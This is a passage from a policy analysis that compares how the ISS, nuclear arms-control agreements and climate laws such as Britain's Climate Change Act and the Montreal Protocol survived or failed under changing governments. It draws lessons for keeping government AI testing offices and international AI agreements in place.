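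For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed canceling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects. Congress kept the agency's funding roughly level, but GAO found that NASA still lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025. Most of its major projects reported effects from the staff cuts.

In February and March 2026, NASA changed its moon plan. It kept Orion, the basic Space Launch System and the goal of a landing in 2028, but paused Gateway and two other projects to concentrate on a base on the moon's surface. Congress had provided $2.6 billion for Gateway only the previous July, and Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates had all agreed to contribute to it.

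The projects that NASA dropped or repurposed included a more powerful upper stage for the rocket and a second launch tower, Mobile Launcher 2. The combined value of the contracts for four of these systems had risen from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, with deliveries up to seven years late, according to the NASA inspector general's *Semiannual Report* (2026). NASA no longer counts $1.6 billion of work on the launch tower as an asset, according to Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026). Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) describes a plan to use technology from Gateway's living quarters in tests on the moon.

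The table compares the main cases at the moment when each project was under threat.

| Project and year | Work spread widely | Needed partners' hardware | Already in operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 1993 | Yes | Mainly Canada's arm | No | Survived by one vote |
| Super Collider, 1993 | Yes, but permanent jobs in Texas | No | No | Canceled |
| Ares I, 2010 | Yes | No | No | Canceled |
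| Orion, 2010 | Yes | No | No | Kept by statute |
| Station, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All partners stayed |
| ExoMars rover, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Europe ended work with Russia |
| Gateway, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Paused |

Every project in the table spread its work widely, so that cannot explain why their outcomes differed, although the contractors' allies in Congress clearly helped Orion. Partners' hardware did not save ExoMars or Gateway while it was still on the ground. The station in 2022 was the only project in the table whose partners already depended on each other's working equipment every day. Seven cases are too few to prove that this dependence was decisive.

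The station is due to close, and Russia and the United States have worked out a joint plan to wind down flights in late 2030. In October, Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026) reported that NASA had asked companies for proposals for commercial stations to follow the ISS. The closing date may move again, because on December 8 House and Senate negotiators announced a NASA bill that would extend the station through 2032, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *NASA Authorization Act of 2026 Ensures U.S. Will Remain Global Leader* (2026). The bill would also keep Orion and the Space Launch System available for the 2028 landing, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Congressional Leaders Announce Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement on NASA Authorization* (2026). Russia has agreed only to 2030, and Congress has to pass the bill before the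 new session in January or start over.

### What carries over to AI safety

An AI testing office cannot copy the station's support in Congress. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the station, some 300 times the American testing office's $10 million. Divided evenly among the 435 House districts, the office's budget would be about $23,000 per district, less than one salary. A larger safety program could create more jobs, but then its suppliers would have reason to defend it whether or not it made anyone safer. Orion's history suggests that lawmakers might also write the choice of contractor and technology into law. That would be more harmful in AI than in spaceflight, because an AI test can become outdated within months.

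Mutual dependence would be easier to build. The British office could test new models for cyber dangers and the American office for biological dangers, with each government relying on the other's results. A president who closed the American office would then also lose the British results, unless Britain chose to keep sharing them. The offices could also barter, with one supplying computing power and the other specialist staff, so that neither would have to ask its legislature for money to send abroad.

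But this dependence would be weaker than the station's. A government that stopped receiving test results might notice no harm for years, and AI companies could keep selling their models in the meantime. Both countries would feel a break sooner if something valuable depended on the tests, for example if their hospitals and banks could buy only models that had passed. The arrangement would also be fragile, like the station. If one office lost its staff or lowered its standards, the other country would have a gap in its defenses and might not find out until it needed the results.

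## Case history: nuclear arms control

Since the 1960s, American presidents have inherited nuclear agreements from predecessors they often disagreed with. Each had to decide whether to keep limits on weapons that a rival was also building. Few other fields have such a long record of leaders inheriting commitments about a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

The legal strength of these promises is a poor guide to how long they lasted. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired on February 5, 2026. The American halt in nuclear test explosions, which began in 1992 and rests on no ratified treaty, was still in effect that autumn.

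| Commitment | Senate approval | Years the US kept it | Final step | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 88–2 | 1972–2002 | George W. Bush gave notice | Soviet collapse, North Korean missiles |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 | 1988–2019 | Trump gave notice | Russian violation, Chinese missiles |
| Open Skies | Yes | 2002–2020 | Trump gave notice | Russian limits on flights |
| New START | 71–26 | 2011–2026 | Fixed term ran out | War in Ukraine, Russian suspension |
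| Iran nuclear deal | Never submitted | 2016–2018 | Trump restored sanctions | The president |
| SALT II | No vote | 1979–1986 | Reagan exceeded a limit | Alleged Soviet violations |
| Nunn-Lugar in Russia | Ordinary statute | 1991–2014 | Russia ended the work | Russia's finances and its relations with the West |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 83–15 | Since 1970 | None | |
| Halt in explosive testing | Related treaty rejected, 48–51 | Since 1992 | None | |

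### Agreements that presidents left

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defenses. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would have a reason to build more. George W. Bush, the sixth president to inherit the treaty, gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Thirty-two members of the House sued to stop him, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

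Pressure to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had been building in the United States for a decade. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan. The next year the Senate voted 97–3 to deploy a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed. Bill Clinton tried to get Russia to amend the treaty and left the deployment decision to his successor, so a Democratic successor might have kept the treaty in a looser form.

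The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile but kept the United States in the treaty. By the time Trump withdrew in 2019, Russia had deployed the missile. China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force in the same range, and American military planners wanted similar missiles in Asia. The Pentagon tested one 16 days after the treaty ended. NATO allies backed the accusation against Russia, although some had pressed for more time to save the treaty.

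The Open Skies Treaty let its members, most of them European, fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Donald Trump gave this as a reason for withdrawing the United States in 2020. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal, but the administration ignored it. Many European allies wanted the United States to stay, partly because they had fewer spy satellites. Joe Biden had criticized the exit but did not reverse it, and by mid-2021 the Air Force had put both of its observation planes in storage.

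The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama never submitted it as a treaty because he had no hope of winning the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs. Most senators opposed the deal, but they fell two votes short of the 60 needed to force a vote on a resolution against it. Trump left the deal in May 2018 by restoring American sanctions, since there was no treaty to renounce. Britain, France and Germany had lobbied him to stay, and his defense secretary, James Mattis, had told the Senate that staying was in the national interest. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and Biden failed to revive the deal.

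### New START and what has followed

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. To win Senate votes for it in 2010, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and the directors of the weapons laboratories endorsed the spending plan.

New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension. Trump's first administration wanted conditions that Russia would not accept, so the treaty was 16 days from expiring when Biden took office in January 2021. He extended it for five years. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) attributes the suspension to problems with how the treaty was working.

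Russia later offered to keep observing New START's main limits after the treaty ended. The United States had not replied by the last day (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and asked for a modern replacement (Sasipornkarn 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). The arms control specialists Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Those six months ended in August. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

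Trump wants the next treaty to include China. China has little reason to accept, since it has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Russia argues a wider treaty should also cover France and Britain.

On November 19, 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Vladimir Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In one hopeful sign, Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to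 Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But earlier dialogues were fragile. The United States broke one off with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China dropped another after a single meeting in 2023 because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

New START was easy to lose because it had an end date. A president who wanted to leave the ABM Treaty had to give six months' notice and defend the decision during that time, whereas New START expired because nobody agreed on a replacement.

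### SALT II, Nunn-Lugar and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1979, Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers. He asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the vote never took place. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty as "fatally flawed", but in office he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviets showed the same restraint.

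Reagan stayed within the limits of SALT II for almost six years, although the Senate had not approved the treaty and he was one of its best-known critics. Military planners had a practical reason to support him, because the Soviet Union could have quickly added warheads to its large missiles and the treaty limited how many each could carry. In 1985 he ordered the Navy to dismantle a missile submarine to stay under one of the treaty's ceilings. He exceeded the limits in November 1986, over the objections of allies, after accusing the Soviets of violations. By then the treaty would have expired anyway.

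Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, started a program in 1991 to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. The program depended on annual funding, which is usually a weakness, and some members of Congress disliked sending aid to a former enemy, but Congress kept paying for it. George W. Bush kept it after a review in 2001. The danger of stolen warheads was easy to understand, American contractors did much of the work, and officials could count the warheads deactivated, which came to more than 7,600.

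By 2012 Russia could pay for its own nuclear security and resented giving Americans access to its sites, so it declined to renew the main Nunn-Lugar agreement. It ended most of the remaining cooperation in late 2014, after annexing Crimea. Nunn and Lugar had built a program that could survive a new American president, but they could not control Russia's circumstances.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most durable of the group. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years because some countries, including West Germany and Italy, were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever. In 1995 the members made it permanent without a vote. In exchange, the nuclear powers agreed to regular reviews and promised to conclude a test ban by 1996.

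The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because most members would be less safe if their neighbors left. Alliances help too, since Germany, Japan and South Korea can rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003. But since the treaty was extended permanently in 1995, states without nuclear weapons can no longer press the nuclear powers to disarm by threatening to let it lapse.

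### The halt in nuclear testing

The United States conducted its last nuclear test, in Nevada, on September 23, 1992. Days later George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill that stopped tests for nine months, then allowed a limited number, and banned them from October 1996 unless another country tested. He disliked the halt, but the bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. The halt has now lasted 34 years, even though Congress canceled the collider in 1993.

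Clinton extended the halt to US nuclear testing and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion. The Senate rejected it in 1999. The ban in the 1992 law also appears to no longer bind presidents, because it had an exception for foreign tests, and India and Pakistan tested in 1998. The halt has nevertheless survived six changes of president, each from one party to the other. A commitment with an 80% chance of surviving each change would have only a 26% chance of surviving all six.

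The weapons laboratories are a large part of the reason the US halt in nuclear testing has lasted. They had long opposed a test ban, so Clinton gave them supercomputers, giant lasers and money for experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. These let them check aging warheads without exploding them. The laboratory directors report every year on whether the arsenal needs an explosive test, and no president has ordered one since 1992. Parliament made a similar bargain with William III, who accepted limits on his power in return for the tax revenue he needed.

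The testing halt also preserves an American advantage. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the United States conducted more than half of the world's 2,000-plus nuclear explosions, so it has the most data. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

Inaction also helps preserve the halt on nuclear testing. A president who wants a full test has to find the money, prepare the site and wait two or three years for a fully instrumented explosion, while opponents organize. An AI testing office needs new money every year, so inaction can close it.

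In late October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department does this testing, and that later remarks by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify the order. The energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. As of October 2026 the halt on explosive nuclear testing was still in place. A blast in a Nevada tunnel on September 30 used only chemical explosives, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, described it as a way to get better at detecting foreign tests (NNSA, 2026).

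Official support for the halt has weakened, though. Kimball (2026), in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, reports that the US Mission to the United Nations now calls the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". American officials accuse China of setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, with less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Under an "equal basis" policy, even a test that small could justify an American one.

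### What verification can save

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured the neutrons their warheads emitted, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Soviet officers could watch the measurement, and neither side had to trust the other's word.

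But the treaty's inspections lasted only 13 years, until 2001. Russia began the suspicious tests several years later, and the United States had to rely on intelligence that it could not fully publish. Russia denied the charge, and the two governments never settled the dispute. Continued inspections would have given both sides a routine for answering questions about a new missile, though they might not have detected it.

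Verification did not keep the United States in the Iran nuclear deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Trump's main complaints were that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, and inspections could not resolve either complaint. Inspectors can reassure a successor who fears cheating but can do little about objections to the terms themselves.

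The dispute over China's alleged test is about cheating, so better verification might help. The Arms Control Association says that the treaty's global network of sensors works better than its negotiators expected, but that the data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the CTBT were in force, but nine more countries must ratify it first, including the United States and China. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, which helped to create the gap in verification that the American government now complains about.

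Britain, France and the United States have proposed talks on monitoring test sites. CNN reported in October that Washington had discussed reciprocal visits with Beijing, but Chinese officials told Kimball's magazine that they had not proposed any.

### Does ratification protect a treaty from the next president?

The record offers mixed evidence that ratification helps agreements last. Each of the four ratified treaties that ended had lasted through the first term of the first president to inherit it, while the unratified Iran deal had not. But the testing halt has outlasted every ended treaty in the table with almost no legal basis, and Reagan observed the unratified SALT II for years.

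A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate to be ratified, so it usually starts with support from both parties. That support would also make a later president less likely to withdraw even if ratification had no legal effect.

Obama left Trump two nuclear agreements, which allows a closer comparison. Trump disliked both, but he abandoned the unratified Iran deal within 16 months and stayed in the ratified New START for his whole first term. The agreements also differed in ways other than ratification. Leaving New START would have freed Russia to deploy more warheads against the United States and ended American inspections of Russian bases. Leaving the Iran deal let Trump restore sanctions at once, and Israel and Saudi Arabia were urging him to leave.

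On this evidence, ratification offers some protection, mostly by showing that both parties accept a treaty and by forcing a president who withdraws to do so openly. It cannot stop a president who is determined to withdraw. Ratification can also bring the verification system into force.

### Changed interests and elections

Elections mattered as well as national interests when the United States left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. The other common claim is that treaties end because interests change, and that elections matter less. Interests had changed before each withdrawal, but an earlier president had faced much the same problem and stayed. Clinton kept the ABM Treaty after the Soviet collapse, and Obama stayed in the other two despite Russian violations. In terms of the survival formula, the changes in interests raised r, the chance that a hostile successor would repeal the commitment,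 and an election then brought such a successor to office.

The Iran deal is the clearest case of an election alone causing a country to leave an agreement. The deal's expiry dates and its omission of missiles were public in 2015. Critics could say that the deal never served American interests, but those terms don't show that American interests changed later. The claim that countries leave agreements because their interests have changed can't be tested if every exit counts as proof of such a change.

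All four American exits came under Republican presidents who had replaced Democrats. Republicans have held the presidency for about 54% of the time since 2001, so if the exits had fallen at random, the chance of all four falling in Republican years would be about 8%. But Trump made three of the four decisions, and counting the two presidents instead of the four exits raises the chance to 29%, so the pattern is weak evidence of a party effect. New START adds some evidence, because it would almost certainly have ended in 2021 if Biden had lost.

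Interests explain well why some commitments survived. Reagan kept SALT II because it restrained Soviet missiles, and the halt in nuclear testing protects an American lead. A commitment can survive an election that its supporters lose if it still serves the government that inherits it. Otherwise it may last for years, but only until a president takes office who wants to end it.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

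Proposals for governing AI borrow heavily from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. These works consistently identify the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: private companies lead AI development, software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes much faster, and governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

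The difference in verification matters most for whether commitments last. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no test of an AI system yet gives a result that all experts would accept, whereas the neutron detector gave one for missiles. Some researchers therefore propose monitoring the specialized chips that train large models, because these are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hatz cites one study's conclusion that this is manageable if governments develop the methods early. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it, which has no close nuclear parallel.

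Several of the works draw a warning from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. According to one study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China's refusal to join a successor to New START fits this pattern. A country behind in AI would probably object in the same way to a treaty that froze the current ranking.

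Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful because it can teach us which nuclear solutions would fail for AI. That seems right for institutional design, but the slow pace of negotiation may be a more basic obstacle. SALT II took nearly seven years to negotiate. If talks on an AI treaty began today and took as long, they would end in 2033, but Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

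Fujimoto and Benz suggest that confidence-building measures, which increase transparency without setting limits, may suit the present better than a treaty. Governments could agree on these measures much faster, but could also drop them just as fast, as China did with its nuclear talks in 2024.

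## Case history: climate law and climate agreements

The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice within ten years. Such reversals are common in climate policy, which makes it a useful field for comparing designs for commitments. Governments have tried targets, taxes, banks, subsidies and treaties against the same problem, and parties that disagree about it keep replacing one another in office.

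### Britain's Climate Change Act

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets rules for how governments must plan, but does not tax or ban anything. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) explains these rules in detail. The central rule is a legal duty to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Ministers first envisaged a 60% cut from 1990 levels and soon raised it to 80%. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised it to 100%, or "net zero".

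A target for 2050 puts little pressure on anyone in office today. The Act therefore requires the government to set five-year limits on total emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years before each one starts. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers can reject its advice, but they must respond to its reports and prepare policies that can meet the budgets.

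In June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), proposed a budget of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990 levels. At least two general elections will take place before that period begins, and a third before it ends. A government can easily promise cuts that later governments will have to make, so the duty to publish a credible plan matters more than the size of the budget.

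The House of Commons passed the Act in October 2008 by 465 votes to five. The Labour government had resisted legislating until the new Conservative leader, David Cameron, took up the idea to improve his party's image. A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, recalled him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. Cameron even wanted the committee to set the targets itself, but Labour refused.

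### What the Act changed

British emissions fell by about a fifth in the eighteen years before the Act and by more than two-fifths in the sixteen years after it. Most of the later fall came from electricity. Coal supplied about a third of Britain's power in 2008, and the last coal plant closed in 2024. But other measures caused much of this decline, including a carbon tax on power stations, European pollution rules and subsidies for wind farms. Governments might have adopted some of these measures without the Act, so its share of the cuts is unknown. The 2008 recession also made the first budget easy to meet.

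The Climate Change Act's effect on procedure is easier to see. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the UK government's plan for meeting the sixth carbon budget was unlawful because it lacked detail. Ministers published a new plan in 2023, and the court ruled against that one too in May 2024. Campaigners could use the Act's planning duty to challenge a government that had repealed nothing and still claimed to support the target.

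But a better plan cuts emissions only if ministers carry it out. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 without amending the Climate Change Act. A government can weaken the policies behind a target for years before it misses a carbon budget.

The Act also influenced laws abroad. Only four countries had a framework climate law when Britain passed its own, and Carbon Brief now counts 69. New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly based their laws on the British one, and those laws would stand even if Britain repealed its own.

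### The end of the British consensus

Labour passed the UK's Climate Change Act in 2008, and none of the five Conservative prime ministers between 2010 and 2024 tried to repeal it. This doesn't show that the Act would survive a hostile government, because the Conservatives had voted for it and no government has yet been elected to repeal it.

It may face one soon. On October 2, 2025, the Conservatives under Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act, which would also remove the committee's legal basis. May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*). Reform UK, a right-wing populist party that led the polls at the time, had already promised to drop net zero. The next general election is due by August 2029.

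The Conservatives' voting on climate law has changed sharply. In 2008, 131 of them voted for the Act and five against. When the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93 on June 24, 2026, all 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026). The day before, the House of Lords had approved a statement of regret about the budget by 61 votes to 60, but the statement had no legal effect (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026).

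Some politicians changed position quickly. Claire Coutinho attacked the Act at the 2025 Conservative conference. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of her government's "unwavering commitment" to its targets. In November 2025, a Labour member read out praise of the Act from the website of Andrew Bowie, another Conservative energy spokesman, and Bowie confirmed that he wanted to scrap the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Energy*, 2025).

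Party competition helps explain both the rise and the fall of this consensus. In 2006 Cameron was trying to win voters who cared about the environment, and Labour did not want to be left behind. By 2025 the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform. Near-unanimous early support can therefore reflect electoral incentives that may not last. The House committee's unanimous vote for an American AI testing office in June 2026 carries the same risk.

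The evidence from local government is more hopeful. LSE researchers found that seven Reform-led councils had scrapped their climate targets but continued work to reduce emissions under other justifications. Insulating a public building, for example, saves money even if the council has no climate target. These councils dropped the commitment but kept some of the work, the reverse of what happens when a government keeps a commitment but underfunds the agency responsible for it.

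### Australia's carbon price and green bank

Julia Gillard's Labor government in Australia created a carbon price and a green bank, both by statute. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election after campaigning hard against the carbon price, and he wanted to abolish the bank too.

Australia's carbon price started in July 2012 and charged large polluters A$23 for each tonne they emitted. The polluters passed much of the cost on to customers, so households saw it in their electricity bills. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, so the policy looked like a broken promise. Parliament repealed it in July 2014.

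Labor had tried to protect the carbon price by compensating households with tax cuts and higher pensions. But nothing tied the compensation to the carbon price, and Abbott promised voters that they could keep the money after he repealed the price. Compensation builds support for a policy only if people expect to lose the compensation when the policy ends.

The green bank, the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, lends to clean energy projects and expects to get its money back. Its statute gave it A$2 billion a year for five years automatically, so Abbott could not close it by leaving it out of a budget and needed the Senate's agreement. Clive Palmer, a mining magnate whose small party held crucial Senate votes, agreed to end the carbon price but refused to abolish the bank.

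In 2015 Abbott's government tried conversion instead, by telling the bank to stop investing in wind farms and rooftop solar. His successor, Malcolm Turnbull, came from the same party but dropped the restriction on wind within months. A later Labor government expanded the bank, which now has access to more than A$30 billion.

The comparison is unusually close because the two policies had the same authors and legal form and faced the same opponent and Senate. The most obvious difference is that voters paid for one through their bills, while the other made loans and earned a return. Palmer's decision also mattered a great deal, and the bank would probably have closed if Abbott had controlled the Senate. Earning money doesn't guarantee that a government will keep such a bank. Britain set up its own Green Investment Bank in 2012 and sold it to an Australian company in 2017.

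### American entries and exits

The United States has had trouble staying in climate agreements since the 1990s. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed such a treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

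Barack Obama avoided that problem in 2016 by joining the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement. Each country sets its own emissions target under the agreement and faces no penalty for missing it.

The Paris Agreement's exit clause delayed Donald Trump's first withdrawal. No country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took another year, so the United States could not leave before November 4, 2020, the day after the presidential election. Joe Biden won and rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. The three-year bar had expired when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later, with most of his term left. A waiting period that runs from the start of an agreement protects it from the first hostile government but not from later ones.

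On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered a much broader withdrawal, covering 66 bodies, 31 of which belong to the United Nations (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). They include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (McBrien, *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, 2026), the 1992 treaty on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. The Senate had approved the treaty without recorded opposition, and Trump had not withdrawn from it during his first term.

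Leaving the Framework Convention is harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can belong to that agreement. Legal scholars disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote to approve it. If that vote is enough, returning to both agreements would take about four months, including the waiting periods. If not, rejoining the convention would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which would make Trump's exit hard to undo even though he could leave without the Senate.

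### The Inflation Reduction Act and the districts it paid

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits to companies that generated clean electricity or made batteries and solar panels, and to households that bought electric cars. No Republican voted for it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Its supporters hoped that Republicans would defend the law once it brought investment and new factories to their districts.

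By most counts, around three-quarters or more of the announced private investment was in districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy tax credits. Almost all of them then voted for the tax and spending bill that cut the credits. The bill passed the Senate on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, as the Inflation Reduction Act had in 2022, and Trump signed it on July 4, 2025.

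| Part of the 2022 law | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electric car credit | Ended on September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar and efficiency credits | Ended early, most of them after 2025 |
| Wind and solar power | Credits end years early |
| Fee on methane leaks | Postponed by ten years |
| Unspent grants | Mostly canceled |
| Battery storage, nuclear and geothermal power | Kept until the 2030s |
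| Carbon capture | Kept |
| Clean fuels | Extended by two years |

Most of the provisions that survived had backers whom Republicans already listened to. Oil companies use carbon capture, farmers grow crops for clean fuels, and many Republicans like nuclear power. Trump was openly hostile to wind power, but several Republican senators won easier terms for wind and solar projects that started construction within a year. Local investment seems to have softened the cuts without preventing them.

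The way Congress voted also weakened the districts' influence. Members could not vote on the credits alone, because the bill that cut them also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts. A representative who thought the tax cuts were worth more to the district than the credits would vote for the bill. Democrats had passed the 2022 law through a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold and needs only a simple majority. Republicans could use the same procedure to cut it, as opponents often can with laws passed this way.

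The credits' popularity with companies was also a weakness. Congress had not capped most of them, so estimates of their ten-year cost more than doubled as forecasters expected more firms to claim them. Wider use gave the credits more defenders, but it also raised the amount Republicans could save by cutting them. And the law was under three years old, so many of the factories were still plans or building sites, and people who might work there had no reason yet to call their representative.

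### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has lasted better than any of these policies. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, starting with the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Senate approved it 83–0 under Ronald Reagan, every later president has kept it, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Trump's list of 66 bodies did not include it.

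One reason is its adjustment procedure. If new evidence shows that a listed chemical is more dangerous than expected, the members can tighten its schedule by a decision that binds all of them, without another round of ratification. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Neither change needed 67 votes in the Senate. Only adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify.

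The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. Industry had reasons to support the Protocol too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected regulation in the United States and wanted its foreign rivals to face the same limits. It was also well placed to sell replacements.

Some of those replacements, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed to phase them down through the Kigali Amendment. The Senate approved it 69–27 in September 2022, according to OPB's *The U.S. ratifies treaty to phase down HFCs* (2022). That was five votes more than it needed, weeks after the party-line vote on the Inflation Reduction Act. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* attributes the difference between the two votes to business, since Kigali does not regulate fossil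 fuels. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the amendment, and some Republicans had lobbied Trump to submit it during his first term, as the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022) reported.

Ratifying the Kigali Amendment required little of the United States that it was not already doing. Congress had passed a law to reduce HFCs in 2020, with support from both parties, and a 2021 rule under that law required an 85% cut within 15 years (WRI, *U.S. Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Phase Down HFC Emissions*, 2022). This is an example of the selection problem, in which treaties look effective when they mostly record existing plans. Ratification did help American manufacturers keep their foreign markets, because the amendment will bar members from trading HFCs with non-members from 2033.

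An AI agreement could copy the adjustment procedure, letting members revise test methods and danger thresholds every few months without changing the core promise. Trade measures, such as restricting sales of advanced chips to countries outside the agreement, might also work. Industry support would be much harder to reproduce. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another and keep its customers, but a developer that has to withhold its most capable model has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

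### Can a policy build its own support?

In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) propose a general strategy for making climate policy last. They call climate change a "super wicked" problem because time is running out, the people trying to solve it are also causing it, there is no strong central authority, and governments keep putting off action they know they need. They compare their strategy to a smoker paying someone on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday, when the cravings will be severe.

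One large reform, in their view, is often the wrong way to start, since it may shock people into resisting and the next government may reverse it. They prefer smaller measures that gain supporters, and they distinguish four processes that can help:

- Lock-in makes a policy hard to reverse from the first day, as a constitutional rule does.
- A self-reinforcing policy becomes more expensive to reverse over time, for example because people learn skills that depend on it.
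- Increasing returns make the policy more valuable to those it already covers.
- Positive feedback brings in new groups whose arrival strengthens the original supporters.

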